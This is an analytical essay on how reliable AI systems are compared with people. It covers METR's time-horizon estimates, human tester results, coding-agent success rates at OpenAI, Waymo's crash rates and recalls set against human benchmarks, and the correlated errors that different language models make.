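Taken literally, METR's curve implies that people who need 99% reliability could trust Opus 4.6 only with tasks that take a person 19 seconds or less. The constant-risk model gives a limit more than 30 times as long, but it clearly doesn't fit Opus 4.6, because it overestimates the 80% horizon by a factor of three.

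### The trouble with a 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be sensitive to any faulty task. Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. If scoring mistakes made three of 228 tasks impossible to pass, even a perfect system would average less than 99%. It also takes about 300 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that a system's failure rate is below 1%.

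Another difficulty is the shape of the curve, which assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain. Models occasionally fail easy tasks, and a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR tested this by treating every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results were now strictly better, and its 80% horizon rose to just over 2 hours. With those two figures, the formula gives a 99% horizon of roughly 4 minutes instead of 19 seconds, about a twelvefold difference.

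METR also tried a version in which no model's success rate can exceed 99.5%, however short the task, so a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist. It based that ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Several of METR's alternative curves predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the standard one, so the data give little reason to prefer any particular estimate of the 99% horizon.

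A single smooth curve may be wrong even in the middle of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the time humans need. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The 90% horizon in the table, 18 minutes, is in this 2 to 30 minute range, so a small change in the success rate can change it a lot.

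The 50% horizon is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Excluding the public tasks, about 15% of the total, would lower the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Models have improved since then, and METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that their capabilities are getting harder to measure.

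METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about the rate of growth, but it doesn't show how long the 99% horizon is now.

### People on long tasks

People also succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR paid skilled professionals to attempt its tasks. Fitting the same kind of curve to their results gives a 50% horizon of about 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.56. That slope is close to Opus 4.6's, and for both, doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success (successes per failure) by about a third.

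A 50% horizon of 98 minutes seems very low for professional programmers. The formula also gives them an 80% horizon of about 8 minutes and a 99% horizon of under 2 seconds. Programmers can obviously be trusted with tasks longer than 2 seconds, so either the curve is badly wrong for such short tasks or the results don't reflect what the testers could do, and probably both.

The test conditions explain some of it. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that the testers earned extra for speed or success, and that they failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran past eight hours. The models had no time limit and failed only by submitting wrong answers. METR gives little weight to its human success rates because it doubts that the testers had enough incentive to persevere. Someone paid by the task who gets stuck after two hours may sensibly move on to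 another, whereas an employee would usually have to keep going or ask a colleague. The testers were also new to each problem. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that someone who already knew the project would be faster.

METR's time horizons are the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, regardless of how often people succeed on tasks of the same length. One proposed alternative is the task length at which the model's success rate falls below that of people. On METR's original set of tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell below the human testers' at about 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon on those tasks was only 2.3 hours.

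Defining human-level as the point where a model's success line crosses people's has the advantage of comparing the model with what people actually do. Requiring 80% success on month-long tasks would be a strange definition if people fail most of them. But the crossing point is extremely unstable when the two slopes are similar, since nearly parallel lines can cross almost anywhere. For Claude Opus 4.5, it came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

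That figure depends almost entirely on the human results. According to the testers' curve, they have a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, Opus 4.5's crossing point would drop to 36 minutes, and it would be more reliable than people only on tasks shorter than that, rather than on tasks of any practical length. METR could settle much of this by paying people well to finish long tasks, and we would probably learn more from that than from testing another model.

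### Why people decline more slowly than a constant risk implies

In Ord's constant-risk model, the probability of success on a task of length t is

probability of success = (1/2)^(t ÷ h)

so it halves with each additional h. With the testers' 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, it would fall to 6% at six hours and 0.4% at twelve, far below the 20% or more that they achieved at twelve hours.

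Ord offers two possible explanations, that testers repair their mistakes and that the results pool stronger and weaker testers. Pooling can produce the effect even if nobody repairs a mistake. Suppose half the testers have a 50% horizon of 30 minutes, the other half have one of 8 hours, and each tester faces a constant risk of failure. On a twelve-hour task, almost all the weaker testers fail but 35% of the stronger ones succeed, so the overall success rate is about 18%.

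To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same people many tasks of different lengths, or record when each person made a mistake and whether they fixed it, as the cockpit audits do.

Opus 4.6's results depart from a constant risk of failure in the same direction as people's. It fails more short tasks than a constant risk would predict from its 50% horizon, and its fitted success curve falls more slowly on long tasks. Zhao proved that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can have the same effect, so this pattern doesn't show that Opus 4.6 has learned to recover from errors. GPT-5's results suggest such a mixture, since it always passed some tasks of a given length and always failed others.

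### Success rates in real research work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a score that a computer can calculate. Agents do worse when the work is messier. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete OpenAI researchers' tasks unaided.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

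Success rates in some categories roughly doubled or more than doubled in seven months, but the October rates are still well below those METR's curve implies for Opus 4.6, an older model from another company, which are about 70% on three-hour tasks and 60% on six-hour tasks. Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

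The gap is wider at higher success rates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests. Naam reads METR's chart as giving Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours.

Much of this gap may come from how people measure task length. Naam notes that a specialist might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's testers did. If so, a 4-hour task on METR's scale could take an OpenAI researcher who knows the code 24 minutes, which is not far from Naam's 16 minutes. The rest could easily come from unclear instructions and faulty tools, which people at work have to cope with too.

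## Crash records of human drivers and driverless cars

Driverless taxis encounter unclear instructions every day, from badly marked roadworks to police officers waving cars through a junction. They also allow the fullest comparison between a working AI system and people, because public records cover the crashes of both in the same cities. Most of the evidence is about Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its competitors publish little or no data on miles driven, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

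### Deaths and injuries on American roads

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, counts deaths and estimates injuries each year. According to its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died on American roads in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, and about 2.42 million were hurt, or 74 per 100 million miles. The death rate is close to the one behind Vance's estimate of one fatal decision in ten billion.

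The death rate has fallen since then. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives NHTSA's estimates as 1.10 for 2025 and 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The half-year figure is best compared with the first half of 2025, when the rate was 1.05.

Even the death rate depends on which deaths are counted. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, uses somewhat different criteria from NHTSA and puts the 2024 rate at 1.30. It also counts 4.9 million injuries that needed medical advice, twice NHTSA's total.

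Crashes involving a drunk driver killed 11,904 people in 2024, 30% of all traffic deaths, and crashes involving speeding accounted for 29%. Many deaths involved both. NHTSA reports that deaths in crashes affected by distraction fell by 75, or 2.3%, which implies a total of about 3,200, or 8% of all traffic deaths. The true number is probably higher, because police can test a driver for alcohol but usually have to rely on witnesses or the driver's own account to learn about distraction.

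Drowsy driving is hard to measure. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, has estimated that drowsy drivers play a part in about 18% of fatal crashes, compared with roughly 2% in official statistics.

These shares don't show how much safer a sober, alert driver is per mile, because nobody records how many miles people drive drunk or tired. Subtracting the drunk-driving deaths but leaving the mileage unchanged lowers the 2024 rate from 1.19 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles.

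### Building the benchmark crash rate

Because a national average is a poor standard for a taxi in central San Francisco, Waymo estimates a benchmark crash rate, the rate at which human drivers crash on roads like those its cars use. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, used the same general method.

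Comparing human drivers with driverless cars starts with choosing a kind of crash that is recorded for both. For years, federal rules required driverless car companies to report almost any contact, including scratches, but people often don't report even substantial damage. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes in which someone reported an injury, an airbag went off, or someone was seriously hurt or killed.

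The second step is to count vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. A company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so the human figure has to count both drivers. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

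Waymo limits the human crash data to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road its cars use. The benchmark leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them for a comparison.

Crash rates also vary within a county, so the next step is to weight each area's human crash rate by Waymo's mileage there. In a hypothetical county, human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of theirs downtown, the right benchmark is 4.8, the rate people would have if they drove where the taxis do.

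The last step corrects for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so police records contain the other 68%. Dividing the recorded rate by 0.68 gives the true rate, which is 47% higher. Waymo's final benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so the figure before this correction must have been about 2.56.

The human mileage data are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting habits may differ between cities.

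### Waymo's record through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had about 182 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,023. Waymo's total includes crashes that other drivers caused.

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
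|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |

Waymo's crash rate varies little from city to city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's advantage in each city therefore depends mostly on the benchmark. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 1,023 crashes expected of human drivers.

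The advantage also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. They did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169. Cautious driving does less to prevent a crash when another driver runs into the car from behind.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the benchmark, a difference of 55, which implies about 3 crashes compared with 58. Chance strongly affects a count this small, so the expected number at Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark. The count could be slightly too low, because Waymo classes a case as unknown until it has the police report.

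Crash totals can be misleading when a fleet is growing. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in the city tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road, but the newspaper's own analysis found that crashes per million miles were falling.

### The Insurance Institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing from the driverless total the crashes that a person would probably not have reported, rather than adding missing crashes to the human total.

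The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024, which covered 977 incidents once duplicates were removed. They dropped incidents that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736. Three researchers read the description of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, and at least two had to agree. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.

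Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver. The cars had driven about 50 million miles, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. This was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate for injury crashes was 0.28, which was 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

The result depends heavily on that reading of the descriptions.

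| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All on public roads in driverless operation | 372 | 7.4 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 |
| Human drivers, police-reported | about 900,000 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate was lower than that of human drivers after the researchers excluded crashes they judged too minor to count. The two rates would be equal if 139 of those exclusions, or 45%, were wrong, which seems unlikely. Dividing all the federal reports by the mileage, without excluding any, makes Waymo's rate almost twice the human rate.

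Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the crash reports. They concluded that their count was probably too high, which would make the comparison conservative, but their percentages don't clearly support this. Police were involved in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the much larger group that the researchers had excluded. Across all companies, that makes about 180 crashes with police involvement, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. The check is inconclusive because police may well come to a robotaxi crash that they would otherwise ignore.

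In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3.60 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.48 for people. Waymo's rate comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, and at the human rate it would have had 1.9. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles, so the result doesn't show that Waymo was either safe or unsafe there. Waymo's later figures, from 21.1 million miles in the city, show a large advantage over people in injury crashes.

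The study also suggests why Waymo's cars do less well in rear-end crashes. In two-vehicle crashes, they hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but they were hit from behind only 40% less often, and that 40% reduction could be due to chance.

### Slow streets, drunk drivers and company data

A common objection is that Waymo's cars drive on easy roads. Nearly half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, though police had not recorded the speed limit in almost a quarter of the human cases. Low speeds make serious injuries less likely, but not necessarily crashes, because slow city streets have more junctions, cyclists and parked cars than wide suburban roads. Waymo's adjustment for area should account for some of these differences, but neither study could compare crash rates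 at the same speed limit because nobody has mileage data broken down that way.

The two studies disagree sharply about San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. They used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's cars had stayed mostly within the city. This difference explains more of the gap than the correction for unreported crashes does. If the lower rate replaces Waymo's San Francisco benchmark and the other cities' benchmarks stay the same, the expected number of human crashes falls from 1,023 to about 575. Waymo's 182 crashes are then 68% fewer than expected, instead of 82%. The size of Waymo's advantage is therefore uncertain, but the advantage remains even with the lower San Francisco benchmark.

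The second objection, which ArthurB made to Vance, is that the human average includes people who are drunk or texting. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe". They consider it equally legitimate to compare driverless cars with how people actually drive and with how well people could drive. Waymo replies that the average is the right standard for measuring the effect of its cars on today's roads, and that nobody has the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate for sober drivers.

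As a rough estimate, if removing drunk drivers cut human injury crashes by 30%, their share of deaths, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to 2.64, and Waymo would still have 75% fewer injury crashes. If removing every kind of impaired driving halved the benchmark, Waymo would have 64% fewer. Drunk drivers can also hit sober drivers and Waymos, so careful driving alone can't bring anyone's crash rate to zero.

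Waymo's cars are also newer than average, and they often travel empty. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Insurance claims also include crashes that people report to insurers but not to the police, though they still miss crashes reported to neither.

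Driverless cars sometimes travel empty, which lowers their injury rate because there is nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81% of their crashes caused only damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had hurt people as often as the others', about 29 crashes would have had an injury or an unknown outcome, instead of 21. Waymo's rate of such crashes would still have been about a third of the human rate. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo has 82% fewer crashes than human drivers in which an airbag deploys in any vehicle. That comparison also does not rely on a correction for unreported crashes.

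The last objection is that the data come from the company. Waymo has to report its crashes to NHTSA, which can penalise a company that hides them, and it publishes the files behind its figures. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, and the IIHS study used those figures too. Two of the three people who wrote that study had also written a checklist for such research with Waymo staff. But the mileage would have to be overstated more than fivefold to explain the difference in injury crashes. A more practical worry is that, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the federal system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. The institute wants companies to be required to report their mileage.

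Extra traffic could also offset a low crash rate if cheap robotaxis led people to travel more. At the rates Waymo reports, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased.

### A driver who never looks away

Waymo has compared its software with a better-than-average driver. In 2022 its researchers described NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict", a computer model of a sober driver who is always watching the right part of the road. The model responds sooner when a danger is sudden and obvious, and later when the danger develops gradually.

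The researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated replacing a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either a model of an attentive driver or Waymo's software. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

The gap between Waymo's software and the model is much smaller than Waymo's advantage over the average driver, and the sample was so small that a few crashes could account for it. The method also makes both look better than they are, because researchers chose cases in which a person had crashed, and almost any other driver would do better on those. A fair test would include the many occasions when the human driver avoided a crash and the software might not have. Waymo also built the model, the simulation and the software under test.

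In an earlier study of fatal crashes in the same area, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is less impressive than it looks, since a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will avoid most crashes that began with someone speeding or running a light.

A collision in January 2026 illustrates another limit of the attentive-driver model. A child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports the company's claim that the car braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6 before hitting the child, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at a much higher speed. That may be true of a human who was also driving at 17 miles per hour, but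 a careful driver might have slowed down earlier on seeing a school and a double-parked car. Comparing how the two react from the same starting speed can't test this.

### How many miles it takes to show a low death rate

Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles reveal little about them. If a car's true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths happen independently, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

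chance of no deaths = e^(−rn)

If a fleet averages r deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(-rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show a rate below one death per 100 million miles with that confidence, a fleet has to drive 300 million miles without a death. If deaths occur, the required mileage rises quickly.

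| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to show fewer than 1 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 780 million |

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Using the human rate of the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require data on about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

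Waymo now has almost 40 times as many cars as that imaginary fleet and has driven nearly 275 million miles, but its driverless cars have been involved in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing down, and another car then hit the rider. Neither Waymo appears to have caused the crash.

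Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Any fatal crashes are included in its roughly three crashes with serious injury or worse, so probably two or three crashes through June 2026 were fatal.

In the data that Teoh and colleagues used, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles (4,895 in 222 billion). This is the human figure to compare with Waymo's, because the 1.19 figure counts people killed. At the human rate, drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage. Waymo's two or three is fewer, but a driver with the human rate would do that well between 6% and 15% of the time. The evidence somewhat favours Waymo but is not conclusive. If fatal crashes continued at three per 271 million miles, Waymo would need to drive about as far again before the upper bound on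 its rate fell below the human rate.

The IIHS study recorded no fatal crashes for Waymo, but this is even weaker evidence. Human drivers would average only about one fatal crash over 50 million miles, and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

These calculations also assume that the fleet has a constant rate. Waymo's total combines several years of driving with different software versions, and a new version or a new kind of road could make the cars safer or more dangerous than they were over that period.

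### Faults shared by every car

The formula's other assumption, that crashes happen independently, is reasonable for people, since one driver's lapse in Phoenix doesn't make another driver in San Francisco more likely to err. But Waymo's cars run much the same software, so a single fault can make many of them fail in the same way, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In its recall filings from 2026, Waymo estimated that 100% of the affected vehicles had the defect.

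The first recall of 2026 followed a single event on 20 April, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40-mile-per-hour road, detected the water and slowed down, but still drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather while it worked on a permanent fix.

The next recall concerned freeway roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five similar events on 19 April. Waymo limited freeway driving, made changes and then lifted the limits. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the roadworks or given more weight to avoiding other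 hazards. Waymo stopped freeway trips again, updated all 3,871 affected vehicles between 16 and 29 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The update didn't end the problem. On 5 November three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department complained that the incidents had come after Waymo's corrections. Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too.

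Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The one for closed freeway lanes still had no final fix. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signals until something blocked its view of the officer.

An earlier fix also seems to have been inadequate. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, since most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

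Waymo reported no collisions or injuries when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in November, so these errors don't count toward its crash rate. They are harmless errors, like the wrong altitudes that pilots enter and then correct. The published comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, so it can't show whether Waymo is safer than people there. Human drivers enter closed lanes too, but no one has published a rate.

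One clear advantage of software over human drivers is that it can be changed quickly, although a bad update would spread just as fast. Waymo changed the behaviour of almost 3,900 cars in two weeks, and nobody could retrain 3,900 taxi drivers in that time.

Shared faults also make the statistics less reliable. Suppose a faulty update killed 60 people before anyone could stop the fleet, that this happened once every 3 billion miles on average, and that the cars killed nobody otherwise. The fleet would average two deaths per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Yet it would have a 90% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, and anyone who then applied the 3/n formula would conclude that its rate was below one per 100 million.

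## Arguments for and against asking more than the human average

People give several reasons for holding AI systems to a higher standard than the average person. One is that a self-driving fleet that kills nobody for years and then 60 people in one night poses a very different risk from human drivers, even if the average death rate is the same. Some of these reasons support a lower error rate, and others support a different way of measuring or managing errors.

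### Rare errors that cost the most

Suppose a clerk and an AI system each make 10,000 payments a year and get 100 of them wrong. Each of the clerk's errors costs $50 to fix, or $5,000 in all. The system's errors cost the same, except for one in which it sends $200,000 to a fraudster. Its errors cost $204,950 in all, about 41 times as much, although both have an error rate of 1%.

Reducing the error rate might hardly help. Even if the system made no small errors, its one large error would still cost 40 times as much as all the clerk's errors. Testing could easily miss the large error, because an error that happens once in 10,000 payments has a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,000. Requiring a person to approve any payment over $10,000 would do far more good than halving the number of errors.

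The severity argument therefore supports counting harm instead of errors, which can favour the machine. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, so their injury crashes were also milder on average. In OpenAI's test of office work, nobody compared the severity of GPT-5's failures with that of the professionals', so the test can't show whether severity justifies a higher standard there.

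### A thousand people and a thousand copies

If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day, independently of one another, an average of 10 fail each day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. If 1,000 copies of one AI model share a fault that stops them all on one day in 100, the average is also 10 failures a day, but there are none on 99 of those days and 1,000 on the other.

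If every failure does the same harm, the expected harm is equal. But an organisation can handle only so many failures at once. Suppose spare staff can redo 50 failed jobs a day. They can redo practically all the jobs the people get wrong. When the copies fail, the staff can redo 50 jobs but must leave 950, so 95% of the copies' failures do their full harm.

*Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) applies this argument to driverless cars. A faulty update, an overloaded mobile network or a power cut that turns off traffic signals could affect hundreds of cars at once, which is unlikely to happen to human drivers. Two of Waymo's recalls in 2026 each covered more than 3,700 cars with the same fault, so the concern is realistic.

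When every copy of an AI system shares a fault, engineers can at least fix it in all of them at once. A company can also try an update on 10 of its 1,000 copies first, so a fault that appears quickly stops only those 10. This doesn't help with a fault that appears only in rare conditions, such as a power cut. People can also fail together, such as when they all follow the same wrong procedure.

### Different models, same mistakes

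Using models from several companies does not fully solve the problem, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

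In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of this agreement may come from wrong answers that would also tempt people. Errors in an answer key would also make models seem to fail together, but they don't appear to be the main cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested rough numerical estimates, flagged 5.5% of the answers in its key as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

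Using a competitor's model as a check may add little independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a less accurate one with downloadable weights. A weaker model may therefore be a more independent check than a strong competitor, although it also makes more errors.

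Shared errors limit the accuracy of a majority vote. On the questions about Colombian law, the best model scored 90.5%, while a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed an available correct answer on about 14% of them.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. The correlations between pairs of models implied that all would fail on only 2.3%. With so few such problems, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but the result suggests that testing models in pairs underestimates how often they all fail together.

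Human errors may overlap less than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The true gap is probably smaller. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and because all the models faced the same outcomes, even independent forecasts would have had correlated errors. The human range came from other research, which may have measured errors differently.

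### Checks designed for human mistakes

Many safeguards depend on mistakes being the kind people usually make. Suppose a reviewer checks the payments in the earlier example. The clerk mostly swaps digits or pays a bill twice, and the reviewer catches 90 of the 100 errors. The system makes plausible payments to suppliers that don't exist, and the reviewer catches only 60 of its 100 errors. That leaves 10 of the clerk's errors and 40 of the system's. For only 10 of its errors to get past the reviewer, the system would have to make just 25, a quarter of the clerk's total.

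On the road, other drivers act as a check on mistakes by reacting in time. Koopman and Widen describe a scenario, based on a real crash, in which a robotaxi turns left across the path of a speeding vehicle because it predicts that the vehicle will turn off. The vehicle keeps going straight, the robotaxi makes an emergency stop in its path, and they collide. Stopping is the right response to many problems, but here it left the other driver with less chance of avoiding the crash.

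Koopman and Widen also imagine robotaxis that brake for no visible reason and get hit from behind twice as often as human drivers, without ever being legally at fault. Judging by the Insurance Institute's study, this hasn't happened to Waymo.

Replacing a person can also mean losing their ability to deal with problems they didn't cause, such as a malfunction on a pilot's aircraft, and error rates don't measure this. But organisations can add new checks. In the example, software that compared each payment with a list of approved suppliers could catch nearly all of the system's errors, making the system safer than the clerk. Checks that depend on strangers, such as other drivers, are much harder to adapt.

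### The person being replaced

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) describes a driverless car that crashes at the average human rate as "somewhere between drunk and sober". To find a better benchmark, Goodall used a study that had recorded more than 3,500 drivers over three years and captured many minor crashes that were never reported to the police.

| Driving | Crashes per million miles |
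|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Sober, rested, attentive and cautious | 13.5 |
| With a child in the back seat | 6.7 |

A driver who meets all four conditions has a crash rate 33% below average, and attention accounts for almost all of the difference. Sobriety makes little difference here, probably because people drive few of their miles drunk and most of the recorded crashes were minor. Sobriety matters far more for deaths, 30% of which involve a drunk driver. Goodall's calculation implies that drivers met all four conditions only about 19% of the time.

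Drivers with a child in the back seat had half the crash rate of even this model driver. The child's presence may have made them more careful, but they may also have been safer drivers to begin with or driven at safer times.

To judge driving software, researchers would also have to compare it with people driving the same kind of car, because a car's equipment affects its safety. Koopman and Widen describe a hypothetical driverless car that is safer than the average car because it has automatic emergency braking, but would be safer still with a person driving. They cite a study in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, yet still seemed much safer than the national average.

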